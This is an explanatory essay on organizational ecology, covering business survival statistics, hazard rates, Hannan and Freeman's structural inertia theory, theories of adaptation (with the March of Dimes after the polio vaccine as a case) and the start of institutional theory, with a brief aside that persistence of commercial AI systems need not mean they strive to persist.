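# Organizational ecology: why persistent organizations survive, and whether the same selection acts on deployed AI systems

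## Populations of organizations and the question of why some last

Organizational ecology is a branch of social science that studies organizations much as demographers study people. Its researchers count how many organizations begin and end, and work out how those rates change the make-up of a population over time. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched the field in 1977. Its best-known claim is that reliable organizations that are hard to change tend to outlive the rest. If so, an economy can fill up with persistent organizations even if none of them tried to persist.

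Most new businesses do not last long. Of the American business locations that opened in the year to March 2019, 51.6% were still open in March 2024, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data reported by Axios (2025). Newer BLS figures for Florida are lower. There, 45.2% of locations opened in the year to March 2021 reached their fifth year, compared with 49.4% of those opened a year earlier (WFTV, 2026). The first year is the hardest, and just over three-quarters of new US businesses got through it in 2025, a lower share than in 2024 or before the pandemic (Kauffman Foundation, 2026). Using BLS data going back to 1994, Rim (2025) found that about a third of new businesses reach ten years, one in five reach twenty and around 13% reach thirty.

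Long-surviving businesses employ a large share of private-sector workers in the United States. The country had about 9.3 million private business locations in March 2025. Grimoldby (2026) notes in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that those opened before March 1993 made up 14% of the total but employed 38% of the workers. Locations less than a year old made up 11% and employed 3%.

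An old organization, such as a hospital or an insurer, probably has written procedures, careful records, trained successors for most posts, and many habits that are hard to change. Somebody may have designed it to last, or it may be one of the survivors from thousands of organizations that started with all sorts of structures, of which the fragile ones closed. The result would look much the same in either case.

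### What counts as an organization, a population and a death

An organization here means a lasting arrangement of people and resources with a stated purpose, rules about who belongs, and positions that remain when the people who hold them leave. A bakery with six staff and a university both qualify. Organizations that share enough features to count as one kind have the same *organizational form*. Craft breweries are one form, and national labor unions are another. A *population* is all the organizations of one form within a stated boundary and period, such as every craft brewery in the United States between 1980 and 2020. In *Research*, an account of his own career, Hannan describes such populations as the field's central objects of study.

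The way a population's boundary is drawn affects every number calculated from it. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the gap between the two main federal counts of private employers had grown to about 1.6 million locations by 2023. One reason is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes a large and growing group of employers who serve elderly and disabled people, and the Census Bureau excludes them.

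A founding is hard to date because many attempts never become organizations. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, a review of the field's early work, Singh and Lumsden (1990) report that researchers usually ignore attempts. They date the founding from when a working entity takes in inputs and provides outputs, or from its formal incorporation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead uses the first quarter in which a business reports having employees (*Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*).

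Federal statistics count an establishment's *death* when it goes from at least one employee to none and then stays closed for at least a year, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Establishment and Startups and Exits* (2019). A beach café that shuts every winter is therefore counted as a closing but not a death. There are about twice as many closings, including seasonal ones, as deaths.

The American survival figures above count *establishments*, which usually means single locations. When a chain opens a branch, the Bureau of Labor Statistics records an opening even though the firm has only expanded, and a branch can close while its firm thrives. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how long organizations last, although newspapers tend to report them as if they were about companies.

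Mergers also complicate the measurement of failure. Business Today's *Why smaller firms face higher failures* describes work by the consultancy BCG that counts a listed company as failed once it leaves the stock exchange, whether through bankruptcy, a takeover or going private. Between 2007 and 2009, the yearly bankruptcy rate of these companies rose from about 1.7% to 4.2%, while the merger rate fell from about 7.3% to 2.9%. The combined rate therefore fell, hiding the rise in bankruptcies during the financial crisis. Also, a profitable company that a rival buys at a high price has hardly failed in the sense relevant to a theory of survival.

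### How to calculate a death rate

Suppose ten craft breweries open on the same day, and two close in the first year and one in the second. The first-year death rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Only eight breweries remain at the start of the second year, so the second-year rate is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. Multiplying the two yearly survival rates, 0.8 × 0.875, gives 0.7, which matches the seven of ten breweries still open.

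A finer measure allows for the moment within the year at which each death came, by dividing deaths by the time spent at risk. In the first year eight breweries were open for a full year and two for half a year, which makes nine brewery-years, and 2/9 is about 0.22 deaths per brewery-year. For the second year the sum is 1/7.5, or about 0.13. As the interval shrinks towards zero, this measure becomes the *hazard*:

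h(t) = lim (Δ → 0) Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ

Here T is the age at which an organization dies, and the condition after the bar restricts the calculation to organizations still alive at age t. The hazard, which ecologists call the death rate, is the chance per unit of time that an organization that has reached age t dies in the next short interval.

The yearly version is enough to show the pattern in the Florida cohort, which began with 75,380 establishments. The last column below comes from the survival figures WFTV reports.

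| Year of life | Share open at start | Share open at end | Death rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 76.6% | 23% |
| Second | 76.6% | 65.5% | 14% |
| Third | 65.5% | 56.9% | 13% |
| Fourth | 56.9% | 50.4% | 11% |
| Fifth | 50.4% | 45.2% | 10% |

A much longer national series has the same shape. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 569,419 establishments opened in March 1994, of which 453,134 were open a year later and 102,360 in March 2017. The loss was 20.4% in the first year and averaged about 6.5% a year over the next twenty-two. The decline isn't always smooth. Among establishments that opened in March 2013, the Bureau found the steepest drop in the first year in every large industry group, but mining and oil and gas extraction lost another 15.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2016. Industry-wide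 trouble can close organizations that have already survived their early years.

One can also calculate a single death rate for a population of mixed ages. ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026) cites Office for National Statistics figures showing 271,000 deaths in 2025 among about 2.9 million active UK businesses, a rate of 9.4%, the lowest since 2006. This rate depends heavily on which businesses the population includes. In transport and storage it was 14.3%, and nearly 87% of that industry's new businesses were sole proprietors or companies with a single employee. British statisticians also count deaths differently from American ones, using tax and payroll deregistrations, and they warn that multiple registrations at one postcode affect the results. Comparing the British and American rates would therefore mean little.

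### Selection with and without copying

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by selection. Its members must differ from one another (variation). The differences must affect how many descendants each member leaves (differential reproduction). Descendants must also resemble their parents in the features that affect reproduction (inheritance). These conditions do not require genes, so in principle they could hold for organizations such as breweries.

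Breweries certainly vary, but it is less clear whether they reproduce. A chain opens branches to a common plan, an employee leaves to start a similar business, or an outsider sees a crowded taproom and imitates it. According to Singh and Lumsden, the sociologists Jacques Delacroix and Glenn Carroll argued in 1983 that a run of foundings encourages this last kind of imitation by signalling to other entrepreneurs that there is a living to be made, until competition for resources deters newcomers. All three are loose forms of copying, and a new brewery may have several "parents" or none that anyone could name.

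A population can change through selection without any copying, however. Imagine 100 breweries, of which 50 are sturdy, with a 5% chance of dying each year, and 50 are fragile, with a 25% chance. After five years about 39 sturdy and 12 fragile ones remain, so that the sturdy share has risen from half to roughly three-quarters. After ten years it is above 90%. Not one brewery has changed or left a descendant. The death rate of the group has also fallen, from 15% in the first year to just under 10% in the sixth, although no single brewery has become any safer. (A falling death rate like Florida's might therefore reflect this sorting, or real improvement with age, or both.)

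This is selection by survival alone, and its effect is limited. Suppose that ten sturdy and ten fragile breweries open every year, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. The population eventually settles at about 200 sturdy and 40 fragile breweries, and it remains five-sixths sturdy as long as the pattern of founding doesn't change. Selection by survival alone also cannot produce a brewery sturdier than the sturdiest one anyone has founded.

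Selection by copying removes the ceiling on the share of sturdy breweries. If founders model their breweries on those around them, newcomers will be sturdy in the same proportion as the existing stock, and the sturdy share will rise a little each year towards 100%. If the copies also vary slightly, some will be sturdier than their models, and improvements can accumulate over many rounds of copying. Claims about selection among organizations often leave unclear whether copying is involved or only differences in survival. Selection through survival alone requires much weaker assumptions, but it also explains less.

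Even the weaker one requires the features to stay fixed while the sorting goes on. If the fragile breweries had rebuilt themselves as sturdy ones in their second year, the population would have become sturdy through *adaptation*, change made within an organization to fit its surroundings better, and the deaths would have contributed little. How much selection explains therefore depends heavily on how readily organizations change.

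The example does not require *striving* either, meaning action aimed at one's own survival. The sturdy breweries' owners may have worked hard to keep them going or never thought about it, and the same death rates would produce the same result. Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence that anything was trying to persist. The same is true of AI systems in commercial use, which their makers keep, copy or withdraw.

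### Four answers

Ecologists argue that some organizations last because selection favors *inertia*, the tendency of an organization's core features to change more slowly than its surroundings. In their view, organizations that deliver steady quality and can account for their decisions are more likely to survive, and the stable structure that makes them dependable also makes them hard to change.

The older and more intuitive answer is deliberate adaptation. On this view, organizations last because their managers are good at noticing trouble in their markets and changing the organization in response. Of the four answers, only this one treats effort as the main cause of survival.

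A third group of sociologists attributes survival to conformity. Regulators, professions and the public expect a school or bank to take a certain form, and an organization that does so gains acceptance and support whether or not that form helps it do its work. On this account, survivors should look alike and need not be especially efficient.

The fourth answer comes from economics. Firms that cannot cover their costs disappear, so the ones that remain behave as if they maximized profit, even if their owners followed habit or guesswork. Ecologists also rely on selection, but they expect survivors to be dependable and quite possibly out of date, whereas economists who hold this view expect them to be close to the most profitable design available.

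### Where the field came from

The "ecology" in the name goes back to Amos Hawley, an American sociologist whose *Human Ecology* appeared in 1950. Hawley treated a human community as a collective that adjusts to its surroundings, and he held that units facing the same conditions come to take a similar form, a tendency called *isomorphism*. In 1965 another sociologist, Arthur Stinchcombe, observed that new organizations die at higher rates than old ones and that organizations retain traits from the period in which they began. Researchers in the field still work on both observations.

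In their 1977 article, "The population ecology of organizations", Hannan and Freeman began by asking why there are so many kinds of organizations, a question Hawley's principle leaves unanswered. Most theory of the time was about adaptation, which they argued could not account for such variety, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article. They offered no data, but they listed internal and external constraints that keep organizations from changing much, and proposed that selection acts on whole populations, which they compared to species. They also said the comparison is imperfect because organizations can learn and can expand to take in new resources in ways that most organisms cannot.

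Six years later Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, whose work belongs to the conformity camp, started from the seemingly opposite observation that organizations are strikingly similar. AcaWiki calls the two starting points completely at odds, which seems too strong. A country can have many forms of organization while its hospitals all resemble one another, so a theory of variety between populations is compatible with similarity within them.

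The evidence came later, in the 1980s and 1990s, when organizational ecologists assembled long records of founding and death for organizations such as car makers, banks, labor unions, newspapers, restaurants and semiconductor firms. Most of this work tested or assumed the principle, stated by Singh and Lumsden, that existing organizations face strong pressure to stay as they are, so a population changes largely because some members die and different ones start. Singh and Lumsden add that critics often misread the borrowing from biology. Ecologists test whether models from population biology fit organizations, without claiming that biology explains them.

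The first half of that principle began as an assumption. Hannan recounts that in 1984 he and Freeman made it a theorem by deriving inertia from an evolutionary argument.

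## The ecological position: selection favours organizations that are hard to change

In 1977, Hannan and Freeman granted that leaders form strategies and that organizations adjust to circumstances, so some of the fit between an organization and its surroundings must come from learning. But they also saw many obstacles to change.

### What holds organizations in place

Four of the obstacles Hannan and Freeman listed are inside the organization. Investments in buildings, machines and specialized staff are hard to move to another use. Leaders also have incomplete information about what their own people are doing and about the conditions each department faces outside. Hannan and Freeman considered politics a bigger problem. A reorganization shifts resources between departments. Some departments lose out immediately, while the benefits come later and go to the organization as a whole, so leaders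 may drop a sensible plan to avoid the fight. The last internal obstacle is history. Once members agree on how to do things, opponents of change can appeal to the shared rules, and some options are never raised. For example, few research universities with falling enrollment would seriously consider giving up teaching.

The other four obstacles lie outside the organization. Laws and taxes can keep a firm from entering a market or, less obviously, from leaving one. Information about the surroundings is most expensive to gather when conditions are unstable, which is when an organization needs it most. An organization that changes can also lose public acceptance, as a state university might if it closed its undergraduate programs. A strategy that would work for one organization may also fail if many adopt it. For example, a brewery might do well by moving into canned cocktails, but probably not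 if forty breweries do the same.

A theory of adaptation could account for several of these obstacles by assuming that managers have only a few options. Hannan and Freeman accepted this but thought such a theory would leave too much out. They also warned that whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit being studied. For example, when a restaurant chain closes its weakest branches, the branches undergo selection and the chain adapts.

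### Core and peripheral features

In a second article, from 1984, Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organization's *core* from its *periphery*, which is much easier to change. The core consists of the organization's stated goals, form of authority, basic technology for turning inputs into outputs, and general marketing strategy. The periphery is whatever can change without disturbing these.

Hannan and Freeman's claims about inertia apply only to an organization's core, so an organization can change constantly in ways its customers notice and still count as inert. A craft brewery can redesign its labels or hire a second manager within weeks without changing its core. Becoming a worker cooperative, or closing the taproom to supply supermarkets with cheap lager, would be a core change.

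Whether an organization is inert also depends on how fast its surroundings change. A newspaper that needs five years to rebuild itself around online readers is inert if its advertisers leave within two years, but not if they take twenty.

### The 1984 argument

The 1984 derivation of inertia has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In modern societies, selection favors organizations that are reliable and accountable.
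2. Reliability and accountability require a highly reproducible structure.
3. A highly reproducible structure resists change.
4. Selection therefore favors organizations with high inertia.

*Reliability* here means delivering a product of steady quality, on time and at the expected price. *Accountability* means being able to document how the organization used its resources, and to convince members, investors and clients that it made its decisions sensibly. The premise that selection favours both is plausible for many markets. A hospital, for example, would probably rather buy surgical gloves that are always decent than ones that are usually superb but sometimes faulty. The premise is less plausible where buyers want novelty, or where nobody asks to see the records.

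*Reproducibility* is an organization's ability to have the same structure tomorrow as today. It requires positions that outlast the people in them and routines that staff can carry out without renegotiating them each time. These also make change harder. Larsen and Lomi (1999), restating the theory in *Resetting the Clock*, write that such positions and routines encourage an organization to keep repeating what it can already do.

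On this account, customers look for suppliers they can depend on, and inertia is a side effect that nobody has to want.

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman assumed inertia and used it to explain why selection mattered so much, but in 1984 they used selection to explain why so many organizations are inert. Their later argument still assumes some inertia, because deaths can sort organizations by their features only while those features stay fixed.

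### A cohort worked through

Suppose that 1,000 organizations start in the same year. Half are inert, and 5% of these die each year. The other half are flexible, and 12% die each year. The higher rate would result if flexible organizations spent half their time reorganizing, with a yearly death rate of 19% during a reorganization and 5% otherwise.

| Years since founding | Inert survivors | Flexible survivors | Inert share of survivors |
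|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 387 | 264 | 59% |
| 10 | 299 | 139 | 68% |
| 20 | 179 | 39 | 82% |

After ten years, about 68% of the survivors are inert. Deaths alone have produced this change, as they did among the sturdy and fragile breweries. Even if the flexible organizations were reorganizing in order to survive, those that reorganized died faster.

This result depends on how often the surroundings change. Suppose that every fourth year a shift in demand kills 30% of the inert organizations, while the flexible ones die at 12% every year. Over four years, 0.95³ × 0.70, or about 60%, of the inert organizations survive. So do about 60% of the flexible ones (0.88⁴), so selection favors neither group. If the shifts came every third year, selection would favor the flexible organizations. The 1984 conclusion therefore holds only if the surroundings are calm enough, or reorganizations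 dangerous enough, that inertia improves survival.

### Age, size and reorganization

Hannan and Freeman then derived claims about which organizations are most inert and which are most likely to die. The full theory has ten assumptions and five theorems.

They assumed that reproducibility increases with age because, as Singh and Lumsden explain, members learn their roles and learn to coordinate, while outsiders come to accept the organization and build up exchanges with it. If so, older organizations should be more inert and die at lower rates. In this process every organization becomes more inert as it ages, whereas in the cohort example each organization kept the same level of inertia throughout. A population of old organizations could be inert because of either process, or both.

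Hannan and Freeman assumed that larger organizations of a given class have more inertia, but they were less sure about size than about age. A large organization has more departments to change, though it may also have more money to survive a failed attempt.

They also derived the claim that attempts at reorganization raise the death rate. An organization that is halfway through a reorganization has given up some of its old routines and hasn't yet mastered the new ones, so it becomes less reliable. Larsen and Lomi describe this as resetting the clock: an established organization again faces the problems of a young one, such as getting strangers to cooperate and finding workable solutions to everyday problems. The new structure may be better than the old one and reduce the risk of death in the long run, but the organization has to survive the transition first. Complex organizations should face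 a greater danger because their reorganizations take longer. (Larsen and Lomi considered the early tests of these ideas mixed.)

Larsen and Lomi also turned the theory into a computer simulation and found that it contains a feedback loop. Reliability increases inertia, inertia discourages attempts at change, and fewer attempts mean higher reliability. Unchecked, this loop would make inertia grow exponentially. They had trouble finding anything in the ecological literature that would stop it, so they added a mechanism in which pressure builds during long periods without change until somebody attempts one. Some mechanism like this seems necessary, since old organizations do sometimes change a great deal.

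### Checking the logic

The four-step argument looks airtight, but it has a gap. Its premises leave room for organizations that are rigid without being reliable, such as an office that makes the same mistakes every year. Imagine 100 organizations:

- 20 are reliable, and therefore also inert, and die at 5% a year.
- 40 are inert but unreliable, and die at 30% a year.
- 40 are flexible and unreliable, and die at 15% a year.

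All three premises are true of this population. Yet the inert share falls from 60% to about 55% over the first four years, because the rigid and unreliable organizations die quickly. It then rises to 62% by the tenth year, as the reliable organizations outlast the others. The conclusion therefore holds here in the long run but is false for the first few years. For it to hold from the start, the argument would need another assumption, such as that few organizations are both rigid and unreliable.

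Gaps like this are easy to miss in ordinary English, so in *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology*, Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues (1994) translated the theory into first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "all", "some" and "if … then". In such a language, you have to state every assumption before you can use it in a proof. They examined the logical properties of the translated theory and derived some new theorems about inertia.

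*Back to inertia* (2000) argued that the 1994 translation misrepresented part of Hannan and Freeman's reasoning, and offered two alternatives. Both reach the inertia theorem from much weaker premises, which more populations are likely to satisfy. But the alternatives reflect different readings of how inertia builds up, and modest additions to them lead to contrary predictions about how death rates change as organizations age. The inertia theorem therefore looks fairly secure logically, but the claim about age depends on details that Hannan and Freeman's original text leaves open. Neither the 1994 work nor the 2000 work could establish that real organizations satisfy the premises.

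### How one change leads to others

Hannan and Freeman had mostly assumed that reorganization was dangerous. Two decades later, Hannan, László Pólos and Glenn Carroll tried to explain why, with a more detailed account of what happens inside an organization when part of it changes.

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003), in *Cascading Organizational Change*, dropped the fixed list of four core features, which they now called "unfounded". Researchers had already been treating a very wide range of features as core. They replaced the list with the organization's *architecture*, meaning its formal rules for assigning work, coordinating and monitoring people, and distributing resources and rewards. In what they call a cascade, a change to one unit's rules may leave the units below it out of compliance, so that they have to change too, which can force changes in further units. Their example is General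 Motors, which adopted a decentralized structure in 1920 and then had to rework its product policy, coordination and finances to match.

The length of a cascade depends on *intricacy*, which is how strongly and complexly the units depend on one another, and *viscosity*, which is how long a unit typically takes to bring itself into line. Suppose a new rule in a hospital's pharmacy forces changes in six other departments, and each takes two months. The hospital then spends twelve department-months adjusting. Departments miss more opportunities while they reorganize, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and a higher risk of death. An earlier paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002), had already derived the claim that this risk rises with the time spent reorganizing, which was only an assumption in 1984.

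In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) proved that, under their assumptions, median inertia in a closed population increases over time. A closed population has no newcomers, like the cohort of 1,000 above. In an open population, a steady supply of flexible new organizations could offset the effect.

They also worked out that selection for inertia is stronger when organizations are more intricate and when their structure is more *opaque*, so that people inside cannot see how the units connect. Selection is weaker when an organization has more *cultural asperity*, which roughly means that its culture is less tolerant of departures from its norms.

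Intricacy and opacity matter because they limit foresight. If managers could foresee a whole cascade of changes, they would start only the changes worth the disruption, and there would be much less reason to expect flexible organizations to die faster than rigid ones. In an opaque organization, a change that looks like two months' work may take two years. The theory gives little reason to expect strong selection for rigidity among three-person design studios, which have few hidden connections, and much more reason to expect it among hospitals or banks.

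This makes the later theory more modest than the 1984 version. Selection favours hard-to-change organizations largely because people are bad at predicting how much harm a change will do, though some are presumably better at this than others.

### Does a reproducible structure have to be hard to change?

The most doubtful premise in the 1984 argument is that reproducible structures resist change. Some routines can make an organization easier to change. A fast-food chain is about as reproducible as an organization can be, since it runs thousands of nearly identical kitchens from the same manual. But the manuals, training courses and inspections that keep the kitchens identical also allow head office to introduce a new way of cooking in all of them within months.

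Hannan and Freeman's distinction between core and periphery partly answers this. A restaurant chain may adopt a new cooking method without changing its core, which consists of its goals, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. Switching from franchised to company-owned restaurants would change its form of authority, and a training manual would not make that change easy.

The distinction works less well for an organization whose routines change its core. For example, a holding company might regularly buy businesses in new industries and sell its old ones, using the same small team and the same procedure each time. Its technologies and markets would change completely every decade or so. One could reply that the procedure is the real core, and that it never changes. That would save the premise but make it hard to test, since anyone free to choose the core after the fact can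 find something constant in almost any organization that has lasted.

The account based on cascades gives a better answer, because it separates reproducibility from intricacy. The chain's restaurants hardly depend on one another, so a change in one kitchen doesn't force changes in the next. A hospital may be no more reproducible than the chain, but its departments constantly depend on one another, so the premise should hold much better for it. The cascade account gives up the general claim that reproducibility brings inertia, but it is easier to test, because a researcher could in principle measure how tightly an organization's units are connected before anyone tries to change them.

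Organizational ecologists also have a theory in which existing organizations do adapt, called Red Queen theory after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In this theory, competition makes each firm and its rivals stronger, so all of them must keep improving to hold their positions. *Fit by founding, fit by adjustment* points out that some conclusions of Red Queen theory contradict those of inertia theory as they stand, and removes the contradictions by refining what "environmental change" and "adaptation" mean. Inertia theory is about populations that change through newcomers, while Red Queen theory is about those whose existing members adjust.

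## The adaptation position: organizations survive by trying to

Organizational ecologists accept that managers make plans, but they give those plans little credit for survival. Theorists of strategic choice, resource dependence and dynamic capabilities give managers much more credit. In all three theories, people inside an organization notice something, make a decision and change something, but the theorists disagree about what those people change.

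### What managers notice, decide and change

By the early 1970s, researchers had found statistical links between an organization's structure and its circumstances, such as its size and technology. Many concluded that circumstances determine structure. Child (1972), in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, objected that this skips a political step, in which the people who hold power assess the organization's position, choose its structure, and decide how good its performance has to be. They may also try to alter its surroundings. Child called this process *strategic choice*.

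Leaders also choose what standard of performance to accept. Suppose a bakery could earn a 12% profit margin but its owners are happy with 4%. They can use the difference to keep a loss-making shop open in the village where they grew up. Owners who are barely covering their costs have no such freedom. Child's argument therefore supports only part of the adaptation position, because leaders with room to choose may use it for something other than survival.

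Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory of *resource dependence* in a 1978 book. In this theory, managers work out which outsiders control something the organization can't do without, such as a brewery's only hop supplier or a charity's largest donor. They then try to reduce the organization's dependence on them. They might find a second supplier, sign a long contract, invite a banker onto the board, merge with a competitor or lobby for a new law. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) describes the aim as getting good terms from partners without depending on them too much. Because managers are changing the organization's surroundings, the organization itself may hardly change, and an inert one could survive this way for a long time.

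Some evidence suggests that this kind of control helps. Astley and Van de Ven cite the economist Richard Edwards, who reported in 1979 that merged companies with less than half of their market failed nearly three times as often as firms with a larger share. But companies that came to control half a market were probably stronger to begin with, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

In a 1997 article on firms in fast-changing markets, David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen defined *dynamic capabilities* as a firm's ability to build, combine and rearrange its skills and resources as its surroundings change. Managers watch for developments such as a new technology, decide which ones deserve investment, and reorganize staff, equipment and routines to match. *The process of developing dynamic capabilities* says this reorganization can extend to the whole business model, and finds that the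 literature recommends decentralized management because it allows a quick response.

This is the most direct challenge to the 1984 inertia argument, because a dynamic capability is partly a routine for changing other routines, like the holding company's procedure for buying and selling businesses. Teece, Pisano and Shuen still accepted that a firm's past investments limit what it can become. Their theory risks circularity. If researchers credit a firm with a dynamic capability only after it has survived a crisis, the capability can't explain why it survived.

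### The Astley and Van de Ven grid

Astley and Van de Ven sorted theories of organization by whether they cover single organizations or whole populations, and by whether they treat behavior as determined by outside conditions or as chosen. These two distinctions give four views, each with a different role for the manager.

| | Outside conditions determine behavior | People choose their behavior |
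|---|---|---|
| **Populations** | Natural selection: the manager is inactive | Collective action: the manager negotiates with other organizations |
| **Single organizations** | System-structural: the manager reacts | Strategic choice: the manager takes the initiative |

Organizational ecology belongs under natural selection. Astley and Van de Ven put resource dependence and Child's theory under strategic choice, where dynamic capabilities would also fit.

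People use the word "adaptation" for both the system-structural view and the strategic-choice view, which causes some confusion. In the system-structural view, managers keep adjusting the organization to outside conditions, and any competent manager would make roughly the same adjustments. Under strategic choice, two managers facing the same market might take their firms in opposite directions, and both firms might survive. The collective-action view adds that organizations can protect one another, for example when rival breweries jointly negotiate the rules of their trade.

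Astley and Van de Ven argued that ecologists credit the environment with a result that comes partly from the scale at which they work. In a study of thousands of organizations over several decades, one firm's decision hardly shows, even if it saved the firm. This is a good objection to arguments that rest on population trends alone. It is weaker against the 1984 theory, which also claims that attempting a core change endangers an individual organization.

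Some ecologists had already conceded that selection has limits. Howard Aldrich wrote in 1979 that selection explains the fate of small, powerless organizations much better than that of large ones with political connections, which rarely die. Paul Lawrence suggested in 1981 that selection might matter most early on, and that survivors that expand into several markets can later adapt to shocks that would once have killed them. Founders' efforts may matter early on too, since Tiantian Yang and Aldrich have found evidence that what founders do affects whether new ventures survive. In *Strategic Choice Versus Environmental Determinism*, Gopalakrishnan and Dugal (1998) argued that strategic choice generally prevails, within limits set by regulation, the age of the industry, the organization's size and the character of its top managers.

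### Why lucky fit doesn't count

*Organizational Adaptation* (Sarta, Durand and Vergne, 2021) reviews 443 articles and defines adaptation as intentional decisions by an organization's members that lead to observable actions. These actions must aim to reduce the distance between the organization and its economic and institutional surroundings.

If a brewery has always made weak beer because its founder liked it, and sales triple twenty years later when drinkers turn to weak beer, the brewery hasn't adapted. It fits its market better, but nobody there decided to improve the fit. Another brewer who switches to weak beer on his doctor's advice and happens to catch the trend hasn't adapted either. He made a decision and acted on it, but he wasn't trying to fit the market. A brewery that sees the trend coming, buys new equipment and goes bankrupt paying for it has adapted, because the definition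 requires only that it try to fit the market.

Excluding accidental fit from adaptation keeps the adaptation and selection positions distinct, because selection can work entirely on organizations that happen to suit their surroundings. If accidental fit counted as adaptation, almost any well-suited survivor would have "adapted", and no evidence could favor one position over the other.

This definition requires researchers to know what people intended. Minutes and annual reports often don't record this, and managers may invent a reason afterwards. Some researchers use a looser definition. *Incorporators, Early Investors, and Learners*, a study of organizations putting evidence-based practices into use, counts unplanned changes as adaptation too. Readers therefore can't tell from its results how much deliberate effort contributes unless they separate out the planned changes.

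### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

The American charity now called the March of Dimes had to decide what to do after it succeeded. Franklin D. Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. According to its own history, it had 3,100 local chapters by the early 1950s, run almost entirely by volunteers. It funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which the government licensed on April 12, 1955, after a trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren. New cases fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

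The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation during this period. His 1957 book, *The Volunteers*, is mainly about the local chapters and how their members helped shape the organization and its future. Its final chapter discusses what happens to an organization that has already done its job. A review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine calls this discussion remarkable.

The foundation soon had to answer that question. Once polio vaccines existed, donations to its polio program began to shrink, according to Arizona State University. Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president since 1938, had several ideas about what to do next. On the day he announced the vaccine's success, he said the foundation was considering mental health, according to an oral history at Columbia University. Three years later, Time's *Medicine* described a "roar of speculation" about the foundation's plans, which O'Connor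 said had been "many years in the making".

On July 22, 1958, he announced that the foundation would work on preventing birth defects. It would also tackle arthritis and keep caring for polio patients, according to a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers. By January 1959 its list included virus diseases and disorders of the central nervous system, according to a local news report held by the Ann Arbor District Library.

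According to the foundation's history, O'Connor had been preparing this move for five years and used opinion polls to help choose the new mission. If so, he began in 1953, almost two years before the vaccine was ready. A charity isn't a neutral source on its own foresight, and the remark about mental health suggests that he hadn't settled on birth defects by 1955. Still, the change clearly meets the definition of adaptation. Leaders saw that their purpose was nearly fulfilled, chose another with the public's wishes in mind, and started funding genetics research and treatment centers.

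It was also a core change, since it replaced the foundation's main stated goal. But O'Connor remained in charge, and the foundation kept its chapters and its way of raising money. It later turned to healthy pregnancy in the 1970s and premature birth in the 2000s.

The March of Dimes case shows that an organization can replace its main goal on purpose and survive, but it is weak evidence of how often this works. The foundation is famous partly because it survived, and it had a national network of volunteers that few charities could match. A fair comparison would include charities that tried a new goal and closed anyway. An organization can also survive without achieving its new goal. In 2003 the foundation set out to cut the rate of premature births by 15% by 2010, and by its own account the rate kept climbing.

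### What survivors should look like

If the adaptation position is right, survivors should have changed more than organizations that died, and their changes should have brought them closer to what their surroundings demanded. (The comparison has to be between organizations of the same age, because those that live longer have more time to change.)

Suppose drinkers stop visiting taprooms and buy their beer in supermarkets. Some breweries close their taprooms to supply supermarkets, some build bigger taprooms, and the rest do nothing. On the adaptation view, the supermarket suppliers should be the most likely to survive. On the ecologists' 1984 theory, these suppliers should be in more danger than the breweries that did nothing while they reorganize, even though they chose the right direction.

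Hannan and Freeman's main reply to the adaptation theorists was that, although leaders do plan, a large organization's market may move again before the organization has finished changing, and internal politics make the result hard to predict. Sometimes the resources that support a whole form of organization disappear, and then small adjustments won't save any of its members.

An invented example shows how slowness and poor foresight combine. Suppose 10% of organizations that stay as they are die each year. Among those that reorganize, 20% die each year until they finish. After that, the annual death rate is 5% for those that chose the right direction and 15% for those that chose the wrong one.

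| Survivors out of 100 after ten years | Reorganization takes one year | Reorganization takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 | 35 |
| Change in the right direction | 50 | 36 |
| Change in the wrong direction | 19 | 16 |

A reorganization that takes one year improves the odds of survival if managers choose the right direction slightly more than half the time. If it takes three years, they have to be right about 95% of the time. Adaptation theorists and ecologists could therefore agree that managers are fairly good judges of their markets and still disagree about whether organizations should attempt large changes.

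With the same numbers, the prediction about direction could hold even if managers had no foresight. Suppose that managers choose by tossing a coin, so that 100 organizations change in the right direction and 100 in the wrong one, and that each change takes a year. After ten years, about 50 of the organizations that changed in the right direction remain, compared with about 19 of the others. Nearly three-quarters of the survivors therefore changed in the right direction. To show that deliberate adaptation was responsible, researchers would also have to count the attempts of the organizations that died, and find that managers chose well more often than they would by chance.

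## The institutional position: organizations become alike by conforming

Managers may change an organization to make it work better, or only to make outsiders think it is well run. Institutional theory, the branch of sociology that explains organizations' similarity by conformity, is mostly about the second motive. Its central idea is *legitimacy*, which an organization or a whole organizational form has when people accept it as proper and take it for granted.

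### Structure for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why modern organizations have so much formal structure, meaning departments, job titles, official goals and written procedures. The usual explanation was that organizations need these to coordinate complicated work. But researchers kept finding organizations where staff often broke the rules and managers didn't carry out their own decisions, which suggested that formal structure does little to coordinate work.

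Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations have much of their formal structure because outsiders expect it. Laws, professions and public opinion supply ideas about what a proper hospital or firm should have, such as a safety program or a personnel department. They call these ideas *myths* because people accept them without checking whether they improve the work. An organization that follows them gets loans and donations more easily and is harder to accuse of negligence.

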